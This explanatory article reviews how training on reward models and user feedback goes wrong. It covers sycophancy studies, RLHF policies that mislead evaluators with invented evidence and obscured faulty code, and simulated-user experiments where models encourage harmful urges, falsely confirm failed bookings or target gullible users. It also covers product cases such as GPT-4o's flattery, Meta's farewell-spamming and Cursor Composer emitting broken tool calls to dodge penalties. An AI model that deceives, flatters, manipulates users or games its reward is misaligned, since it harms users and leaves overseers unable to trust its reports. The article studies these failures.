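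To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they measured the highest quality that best-of-N sampling reached, with N up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line.

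Returns clearly diminish, but the shape of the curve is less certain. A curve based on log M did almost as well as one based on √(log M) for the smallest proxy, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the researchers added random errors to the labels. √(log M) had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies when the labels had no added errors. The researchers also added data through new prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the improvement may come as much from the variety of prompts as from the number of comparisons.

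Like the 2022 study, this one had no human judges. It selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool instead of training a policy. A policy in training can write answers that such a pool would almost never contain, and the reward model's errors on those answers may be larger.

### When a KL penalty can't hold the policy back

A KL penalty works only if the reward model's largest errors are rare enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) distinguish light-tailed errors, whose extreme values are extraordinarily rare, from heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are rare but much more common. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies obtain arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the reference model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

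Suppose the chance that an answer's score is too high by more than t is 1/t². Errors above a million then occur once in a trillion answers. A policy could give such answers 0.1% of the time and otherwise behave like the reference model. Its average reward would rise by at least 1,000, but its KL divergence from the reference model would be only about 0.02, so even with β = 1,000 the penalty would be about 20. Users would notice almost no change, because 99.9% of the answers would be the same.

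If the errors instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average error by 1,000 would take a KL divergence of at least 500,000. The difference arises because the KL divergence depends on the logarithm of how rare an answer is, and heavy-tailed errors grow much faster than this logarithm. With such errors, the average of exp(r/β) is infinite for every β, so Z doesn't exist and the objective has no best policy. A policy could always score higher by shifting a little probability to even rarer answers with larger errors.

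Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed, the best policy becomes arbitrarily useful as the KL penalty weakens. They also searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found results consistent with light tails. The danger therefore seems to lie mainly with future sources of reward, which they warn could have heavy-tailed errors because heavy-tailed distributions are common in real-world applications.

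A biased reward can still be unsafe when its errors have light tails. In the baking example, the error never exceeds 0.20, yet agreement reaches 96% because nothing in the reward favours the truth.

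## Exploiting the person who judges

A more accurate reward model doesn't help when the human judgement it predicts is wrong. If readers approve the spoon-for-spoon baking answer because it is crisp, the policy will learn to give that answer even if the reward model predicts every reader's thumbs up perfectly.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three quantities: whether an answer is correct, whether a person approves it, and the score used for training in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When a policy exploits only the score, people can often see that the answer is bad and reject it, but when it exploits the people themselves, they approve the answer without noticing the fault. The policy may exploit a judge's liking for agreement, lack of time or knowledge to check the answer, or state of mind, which the policy's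 own answers can change.

### A taste for agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) examined which features of an answer predict that people will choose it. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic preference dataset on 23 features, such as truthfulness and how well each answer matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted people's choices for 71.3% of new pairs, making it about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

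No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. An effect of six points is close to the 55% preference that optimisation turned into a 96% habit in the baking example, but these comparisons also rewarded truthful answers, which the baking example did not.

With both incentives present, optimisation had mixed effects. When the researchers used the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers deferred less to users' wrong suggestions and repeated fewer of their mistakes. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model more often repeated users' mistakes and slanted its feedback toward what they liked. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training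 probably contributed.

Sharma and colleagues also tested 266 common misconceptions. For each, they prepared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user, chosen by a reward model from 4,096 attempts. Claude 2's reward model scored this answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers had no internet access and were not the users who held the misconceptions. Users who do hold them may prefer the agreeing answer more often.

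*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three preference datasets, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing was appropriate. Training a reward model on such data somewhat encourages it to favour agreement, but doesn't encourage flattery in all cases.

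#### When agreement affects a decision

People also rate agreement highly when it may lead them to behave worse. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns.

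Replies that sided with participants made them feel more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined conflicts and by 25% in the real ones. They also made participants less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28%, 21% and 10%. Even so, participants trusted the agreeing chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. They also rated the quality of its replies 9% higher in both of the experiments reported in the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues.

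Neither a warmer tone nor being told that a person had written the reply made a significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. The agreement itself seems to have swayed them. In the preprint's exploratory analysis, the agreeing replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. The experiments measured intentions rather than actual apologies. The third experiment showed that agreement strengthened people's opinions of themselves, but it couldn't show whether those opinions were wrong, because nobody had established who was at fault in the real conflicts.

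This preference may have a limit. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy questions with GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model either had no special instructions or was told to put accuracy before agreement, to agree gently, or to agree strongly even at the expense of accuracy. On a five-point scale, participants rated the accuracy-first version 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly agreeing one. They rated it 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the version without instructions.

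Neither agreeing version did significantly better than the version without instructions, which may already have been about as agreeable as people want. But with only about 50 people in each group, the study could have missed a small preference, which optimisation can enlarge. The instructions also changed the model's tone, not just its willingness to disagree, so participants may have disliked how it disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

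Naveed and Fain found a smaller effect on what people did than Cheng and colleagues had. Participants changed their opinions roughly equally often with every version. In a second study, 198 people revised emails using the model's feedback, and the quality of the final emails didn't differ detectably.

Users may fail to notice sycophancy while they concentrate on a task. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices used a more and a less sycophantic chatbot to solve technical problems. They rated the less sycophantic one higher for offering alternative ideas and for how much they felt they had improved, but they didn't clearly distinguish the two on helpfulness and reliability. One participant rated the less sycophantic chatbot as unreliable because it had rejected a mistaken theory that the participant still believed, so training on that rating would penalise a correct answer.

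People can recognise sycophancy when asked about it, but giving a thumbs-up doesn't require them to consider it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants' sycophancy ratings were 2.32 standard deviations higher for highly sycophantic chatbots than for less sycophantic ones. Awareness may not protect people either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels change how people see such a chatbot but not how much it sways them.

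### Too little time to check

A judge who wants only the truth can still approve a wrong answer if checking it takes too long. Wen and colleagues tested this with people they paid more for correct judgements.

In the first task, a policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem. They could run the program and write their own tests. Both tasks have known correct answers, so the researchers could compare approval with accuracy.

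The policies had 7 billion parameters. For the questions, the researchers trained one policy against a reward model that had learned from judgements of similar arguments, and another against a reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. They had too few human judgements of programs, so they used an automatic reward for that task. A program earned 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. This imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

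| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Actual accuracy hardly changed. The last column covers only the questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in how many it got wrong can't explain the increase. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

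This also affects what further feedback from the same evaluators could teach. If half the outputs are correct, the average difference in reward between correct and wrong answers equals

1 − 2 × (error rate).

Under that assumption, it falls from 0.37 to 0.09 for programs and from 0.14 to −0.17 for questions with the first reward. In the second case, approval would on average reward wrong answers. Here training itself led evaluators to approve more wrong answers, whereas random mistakes stay equally common as the policy changes.

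The trained policies made mistakes harder to catch. Their arguments were more consistent, whereas a policy before training might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. They also invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. Their incorrect programs were harder to read and had fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators looked for first. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but typically failed the first test an evaluator tried.

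The evaluators were as careful after the policy was trained as before. They still used the full three minutes on the questions, and they spent slightly longer on the programs. Yet between 71% and 90% of them made more mistakes, depending on the task and reward. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. This suggests the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

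The researchers also tried to detect misleading programs from the policy's internal activity. Their classifier was almost perfect on a model that others had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but not much better than guessing on this policy. A detector that works on deliberately trained deception may therefore miss misleading answers that arise from ordinary training.

The experiment used small models and short time limits, and evaluators could only mark answers right or wrong. More time or more detailed feedback might have improved their judgements. But the evaluators were more careful than many of the people whose ratings train chatbots. Wen and colleagues point out that anonymous users often spend about a minute on a comparison.

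### Working on the user's state of mind

An evaluator hired to find errors wants to find them, but a chatbot's user may want comfort or permission. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested what training on thumbs up and thumbs down could do in conversations with such users.

The researchers started with a safety-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta. In each round, the model held thousands of conversations with simulated users, and a second language model rated each conversation from the user's point of view. The researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth as approved and the worst-rated sixteenth as disapproved, then trained the model on these labels with KTO. The next round used the updated model, so the judgements were always on-policy.

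| Setting | What the simulated user brings | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A strong urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | To encourage the urge, sometimes with advice on acting on it |
| Booking assistance | A request for a booking, which the booking tool then fails to make | To claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as though nothing had failed |
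| Action advice | Uncertainty about whether to do something harmful | To leave out the dangers, so that the user goes ahead |
| Political questions | A question that reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model's behaviour was almost entirely safe, apart from some cases of action advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings and then became more extreme. KTO explores only by random sampling, so small differences between mostly harmless answers must have been enough to start the harmful behaviour.

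In the booking setting, users can't see the tool's error message, so they give a high rating to a false confirmation. In the action-advice setting, the policy changes what the user does. One simulated user wonders whether to skip a dose of medicine that prevents the rejection of a transplanted organ. The policy suggests taking a break, and the user skips the dose and reports feeling wonderful. Simulated users who take the harmful action have a good experience at first, which can raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation, while the damage would come after the rating.

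#### Targeting a small minority

Most people would presumably not reward a chatbot for telling them to take heroin. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. A stored profile, like the memory some chatbots keep, described each user as either gullible or independent, and only the gullible users rated harmful encouragement highly.

Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the policy learned to encourage them and behaved well with everyone else. The researchers showed the trained policy a message from a chef who admits to shouting at his staff and his wife and asks for help with his anger. When the message came with the independent user's profile, the policy praised his honesty and offered to explore the causes, but with the gullible user's profile, it told him to assert his dominance.

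The good judgement of the other 98% didn't prevent this, because the best policy under the KL-penalised objective is determined separately for each input, which here includes the user's profile. Ratings from independent users therefore change only the best answers to independent users. A smaller share of gullible users gives the policy fewer examples to learn from, but it doesn't change the best answers to them. In practice, the policy must also be able to distinguish the two groups. In follow-up experiments where half the users were gullible, it could sometimes do so from subtle differences in their first messages, though in some cases it had slightly more trouble.

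Paid annotators are less exposed to this kind of targeting. The policy's input usually contains nothing about the annotator who will judge an answer, so the policy can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

#### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues mixed data from two existing safety datasets into the training data, but this didn't reduce harmful behaviour much, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the examples. The safety examples presumably taught the policy how to treat ordinary requests without changing what gullible users rewarded.

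They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point harm scale. In another version, they added the rejected conversations to the disapproved examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was consistently best.

In therapy talk and political questions, the filter caught many harmful conversations, but the policy still learned to be harmful from borderline ones that passed. If users always prefer the slightly worse of two acceptable answers, training may keep pushing the policy in that direction, even to answers the filter would reject.

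In the booking setting, the filter stopped the policy from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the policy found another way to hide failures. One user wanted a film festival pass and mentioned being worried about the subtitles. When the booking tool failed, the policy didn't report the error, but agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first.

#### Simulated users

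The main limitation is that language models played the users, so no real person rated the answers. The researchers also designed the settings so that harmful answers would earn high ratings. The results show how training on such ratings affects a model, but they don't measure how often people give them.

Williams and colleagues reply that their conclusion doesn't depend on typical users behaving this way, because a small minority of such users is enough. They also argue that repeatedly deploying such a policy to real people would be very expensive and could be unethical. They cite Wen and colleagues as evidence that similar effects occur with real people when less is at stake. They expect users to be easier to exploit than hired evaluators.

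The reply is reasonable, but the main test also used profiles that gave clear evidence of gullibility and collected a rating for every conversation. If real users rated 0.6% of turns, as in the developer chat tool, a million turns would yield 6,000 ratings. A 2% minority would contribute about 120 of them, unless vulnerable users rate more often than others. A large service could still collect enough of these ratings over time, so their scarcity would probably slow the learning rather than prevent it.

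### What standard tests detect

Williams and colleagues evaluated their trained policies on two sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues and a standard test for toxic language. The first sycophancy test measures whether answers to factual questions shift toward the user's suggestion. The second measures whether feedback on a text depends on what the user says about the text. Higher scores are worse.

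| Policy | Sycophantic answers | Sycophantic feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gullible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gullible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Action advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

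The tests showed some signs of trouble with political questions, and with therapy talk when every user was gullible. They did not detect the lies about bookings, and the policy that targeted 2% of users scored no worse than the original model. Action advice lowered all three scores. Safety data produced the best scores for sycophantic answers and toxicity, but the policy still encouraged harmful urges.

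These tests contain no gullible profiles or failed bookings, so they never trigger the behaviour. A developer can instead have a language model inspect conversations like those used in training. Such inspection identified open encouragement of harm fairly well, but could miss subtler cases in booking assistance and action advice. Outsiders usually don't have the training conversations, so they can't run this check. Reading the policy's reasoning may not reveal the behaviour either. When Williams and colleagues gave trained policies a private space to reason, they occasionally found apparent plans to manipulate the user, but more often justifications for whatever training had rewarded.

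#### Sycophancy in recent models

Ordinary sycophancy is easier to measure, and recent models still show a lot of it. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When an online community had judged someone to be in the wrong, the models sided with that person in 51% of cases.

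Naveed and Fain tested GPT-5.4-mini with the same instructions as in their user studies. The table omits the gently agreeing version. GPT-4o scored validation, framing and feedback.

| Measure | Accuracy first | No special instructions | Strong agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user's stated view on a survey of language researchers' opinions | 54.8% | 71.7% | 89.5% |
| Answers correctly after repeated pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 8.7% |
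| Validates the user | 50.1% | 78.4% | 94.3% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 20.3% | 50.5% | 71.6% |
| Sides with both people in the same conflict | 19.4% | 24.6% | 62.7% |
| Gives warmer feedback when the user likes the work | 65.2% | 94.7% | 90.4% |

The first measure offers two answers, so a model whose answers didn't depend on the user's view would agree with it about half the time. The last measure leaves out ties. All versions scored between 53% and 54.3% on general-knowledge questions without pressure, so the instructions changed how readily the model gave in to pressure, not its general knowledge. Instructing the model to put accuracy first recovered much of the accuracy lost under pressure, but participants in the user study liked that version least.

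Sycophancy also varies by type, which a single score would hide. Without special instructions, the model almost always gave warmer feedback on work that the user liked, even more often than the strongly agreeing version did. But it sided with both people in a conflict only a quarter of the time.

Models may now be less likely to give way when a user simply challenges their answer. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user asked whether it was sure. In a similar test, GPT-5.4-mini switched from a right answer to a wrong one between 4.2% and 15.4% of the time, depending on its instructions. These figures don't show how large any improvement is, because they measure different things: a model can apologise without changing its answer.

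Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, traced this behaviour through 13 versions of openly available models, from the original language models to the released chatbots. The original models rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every version with later training sometimes did. When the user suggested a specific alternative, most of these later versions abandoned firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Later training includes imitating example answers as well as preference training, so human preferences may not be the only cause.

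## Products trained on their users' reactions

The manipulation experiments used language models as simulated users, but some companies have trained products on real people's reactions. OpenAI, Meta and Cursor, which makes a code editor, have each published what they rewarded, what they gained and what went wrong. Nearly all the figures come from the companies, and outsiders can't check them without the logs. Each company also decides which of its failures to describe.

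### ChatGPT: thumbs as an extra reward

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the chatbot became noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its chatbot on a weighted mixture of rewards, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. In its early assessment, OpenAI concluded that together the changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

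OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how testing each change separately could miss the problem. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, and each of three changes raises the flattering answer's relative score by 0.4 points. The flattering answer trails by 0.6 after one change and by 0.2 after two, but leads by 0.2 after all three. If the reference model flatters 30% of the time and 1/β is 10, the best policy flatters 0.1% of the time after one change, 5% after two and 76% after three.

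Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked.

#### Why the tests passed it

Before a launch, OpenAI ran automatic tests of ability and behaviour, checked safety, had experienced staff talk to the model, and gave it to a small group of users in an A/B test. An A/B test randomly assigns users to the old or the new version and compares the results. The results of the automatic tests generally looked good, but none of the automatic tests used to approve launches measured sycophancy.

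The A/B test compared the versions on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Thumbs ratings were therefore used both to reward the model during training and to judge whether the training had worked. A model trained to earn approval should do well on such a test, whether or not its answers are better. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the test preferred the new version and were more likely to come back to it daily. The higher rate of return is weak evidence of better answers, because people may also return for flattery.

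Some staff who tried the model said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers, and it launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

Users began complaining publicly as soon as the update was out. The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday night OpenAI had changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that the last couple of updates had this problem. The reward added in April can't explain the behaviour of a model released in March, so it was probably one cause among several.

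#### The promised changes

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback, and OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In its second post, OpenAI promised that behaviour problems could block a launch even when the A/B test results were good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give expert testers' judgement more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It didn't promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, and it still described them as often useful.

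Long-term satisfaction may be a better goal than a thumbs up, but it doesn't separate good advice from advice that users like. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, some users said they felt as if they had lost a friend. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

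OpenAI later scheduled GPT-4o's retirement for 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) estimates could be about 100,000 people. Some of them campaigned to keep it, and their devotion would count as a success under a measure of long-term satisfaction.

### Meta AI: a reward for hearts

Meta has published more detailed numbers than OpenAI on this kind of training. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the Meta AI chatbot on "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can add to a message by pressing and holding it. Users do this for about 0.1% of messages.

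The researchers chose hearts partly because users who gave them were more likely to be active in their second week. Giving a thumbs up was less strongly linked to returning. These are correlations across users, so they don't show that training a chatbot to attract more hearts would bring more people back.

They trained a reward model to predict hearts and tested it on ten earlier versions of the chatbot. Each version's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that version had produced among real users. But none of the ten had been directly optimised for hearts, so this result is weak evidence of how well the score predicts hearts once a policy is trained to raise it.

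#### Three weights

The researchers then trained three policies, each with 70 billion parameters, that differed only in the weight their training gave to hearts. In repeated rounds, each policy wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the one that scored highest, with a KL penalty to limit its drift. Training for all three gave a weight of 0.7 to a reward for helpfulness and 0.3 to one for safety, both learned from expert annotators.

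| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The changes in hearts come from an A/B test with about a million prompts for each policy. At a base rate of 0.1%, the 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million messages, up from 1,000. The 95% confidence intervals are about 1% to 19% for the lower weight and 19% to 37% for the higher one. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though the test assigned whole users to a policy and one user may send many prompts.

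The helpfulness scores come from a Bradley–Terry reward model, whose zero point is arbitrary, so a fall of 16% doesn't mean that answers were 16% less helpful. The two policies can still be compared, and tripling the weight on hearts quadrupled the loss of helpfulness. Safety scores also fell, by a similar amount for both policies. The paper's introduction nevertheless describes the increase in hearts as achieved while maintaining helpfulness and safety.

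#### Saying goodbye

The policy with the highest weight on hearts began ending conversations that users hadn't finished. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye, and again after each further message. Another version answered a greeting by saying that it had been nice to chat.

Users often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. In the training data, the farewell came at the end of a conversation that had gone well, but the policy learned to produce the farewell without the good conversation before it. Both policies trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. This fits the same explanation, since a question keeps the conversation going.

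Han and colleagues record visible reward hacking only at the higher weight, because only that policy repeated its farewells. But the use of "bye" had already nearly tripled at the lower weight, and that increase was about three-fifths of the total rise. A developer who waits until conversations become absurd will notice the problem late.

The farewells also explain little of the gain. If a message with "bye" remained twice as likely to get a heart, the rise from 0.72% to 2.8% of messages would add only about 2% to the number of hearts. Most of the 28% must have come from something else, probably tone. The answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Some users surely enjoyed the warmer style, so this part of the gain may be a real improvement for them. The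 reward model's scores can't show whether it is, since the model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

Han and colleagues remedied this by using the lower weight, which they describe as a healthy balance. For future work, they suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer scores well on helpfulness. A farewell would then earn the reward when the user was leaving, but not when the user had just said hello.

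### Meta's characters: engagement as the goal

*CharacterFlywheel*, from another Meta team, describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. This team also saw that users tend to react at the end of a conversation, and it eventually decided not to use predicted thumbs ratings directly in reinforcement learning.

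Besides the neglect of clarifying questions, the developers found three faults in models that predict users' reactions. People often pressed thumbs up when saying good night, so flattering farewells scored well. Approval rates differed greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict reactions by recognising the type of conversation. The models also relied too much on whether the user had seemed happy earlier, which the latest answer couldn't have caused.

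The team therefore took its main reward from trained annotators, who compared pairs of answers for how engaging they were. It ultimately used predictions of whether the user would give a thumbs up or continue the conversation only to help choose training examples. A model writes several answers, the reward models score them, and the next version learns to imitate the best. Users' reactions still influence training, but the policy can't keep searching for answers that raise the predicted reaction.

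#### A version that scored too well

The failure of version 12 was another reason not to train directly on predicted reactions with reinforcement learning. Before deploying a version, the developers used reward models to compare its answers with the previous version's. A win rate of 50% would mean no difference, and successful versions usually won 50% to 65% of comparisons on prompts from user traffic. Version 12 won 70.7% on user traffic but only 43.7% on conversations from internal testing.

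In a week-long A/B test, version 12 barely changed the breadth of engagement (+0.05%) and reduced its depth by 2.9%. Version 11 had raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%. The developers concluded that version 12 had moved into a region where the reward model was unreliable, the same kind of failure as in the experiments with gold and proxy reward models. They now treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning, and they aim for a win rate of about 60% on new versions, with a maximum of 65%.

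Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit and raised engagement again. The exact limit is poorly supported, since it is based on eight deployed versions and one clear failure. It also works only if the reward model's preferences are roughly right. A small bias toward flattery could grow over many versions that each win 60% of their comparisons.

Emojis had also become much more common by version 12. To find out why, the developers removed emojis from the reward model's input so that it couldn't reward them directly. The average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The developers attribute this to the policy imitating emojis in earlier turns of the conversation, and they now clean those turns before training. The reward model may also have given higher scores to a cheerful tone, which tends to come with emojis.

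#### What engagement leaves out

For this product, engagement was the goal, not a stand-in for good answers. Breadth is the average share of days in the test period on which a user was active. Depth is the average amount of activity among users who were active at all. Depth can rise because the least interested people leave. If three people send 10, 10 and 1 messages, the average is 7, but it rises to 10 if the third person stops using the product. The developers report both measures, which guards against mistaking such a rise for greater engagement.

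Neither measure shows whether the conversations helped people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more. In either case, these users would be among the product's best results on an engagement metric.

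Meta did track more than engagement. It screened answers for safety, and the share that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. But other abilities suffered, and version 7 scored 50.5% on a test of competition mathematics, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it was built on. The team's list of important production measures includes emojis, preachy answers and positive sentiment, but not sycophancy. The share of answers with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%. The developers count this as an improvement, and it may be one, but a chatbot that agreed more readily with its users would probably show the same rise.

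### Cursor Tab: when to stay silent

A programmer's reaction to suggested code is more closely tied to whether the code is useful. Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. The model handles over 400 million requests a day.

Unwanted suggestions interrupt people, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. One solution is to train a second model to predict acceptance and hide suggestions with a low score. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, instead built the decision into the reward. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

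0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The expected reward is positive when p is above 25%, so the best policy is to make a suggestion only then. More generally, if the reward is a for acceptance and −c for rejection, the threshold is c / (a + c). Rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 would raise it to 50%. The developer sets how cautious the model should be through the ratio of the two rewards, and the model never has to output a probability.

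The zero reward for showing no suggestion matters as much as the other two values. Rewarding acceptance rate alone would favour a model that made only a few obvious suggestions. Under Cursor's rule, such a model would lose positive expected reward each time it hid a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion. Otherwise, a model could presumably earn more by splitting one useful change into several small ones.

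Cursor updates the model from fresh user reactions, and it takes 1.5 to 2 hours after releasing a version to collect enough data for the next step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), but users were interrupted less often. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and the unwanted ones would have fallen from 70 to 49.

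Jackson and colleagues report no reward hacking by Tab. The model's choices are limited, and the programmer can usually read a short suggestion before accepting it. Acceptance still doesn't prove that the code is right, because the programmer may delete it a minute later or find a bug the next week.

### Cursor Composer: failures that nobody scored

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, has more ways to exploit its reward because it reads files, runs commands and edits code across a whole project. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle of about five hours that turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, runs it through a fixed set of tests and releases it.

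In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The model also responded 10.3% faster. Two reward hacks appeared during this work.

#### Broken tool calls

Composer has to write a tool call in a valid format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer then learned to write invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because these calls never received a negative reward.

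Discarding these cases affects training much as a reward of 0 would, and in basic policy-gradient training the average effect is the same. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and Composer can complete a certain task 20% of the time. A real attempt then earns −0.6 on average, which is worse than the 0 that a broken call effectively receives. Each failed attempt lowers the probability of valid calls and shifts some of it to broken ones, which receive no penalty that would reverse the shift.

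The same arithmetic teaches Tab to stay silent. Cursor deliberately gave silence a reward of zero in Tab, but accidentally did the same for broken calls in Composer. It fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call is penalized as much as a failure, a genuine attempt is better whenever it has any chance of success.

#### Questions instead of edits

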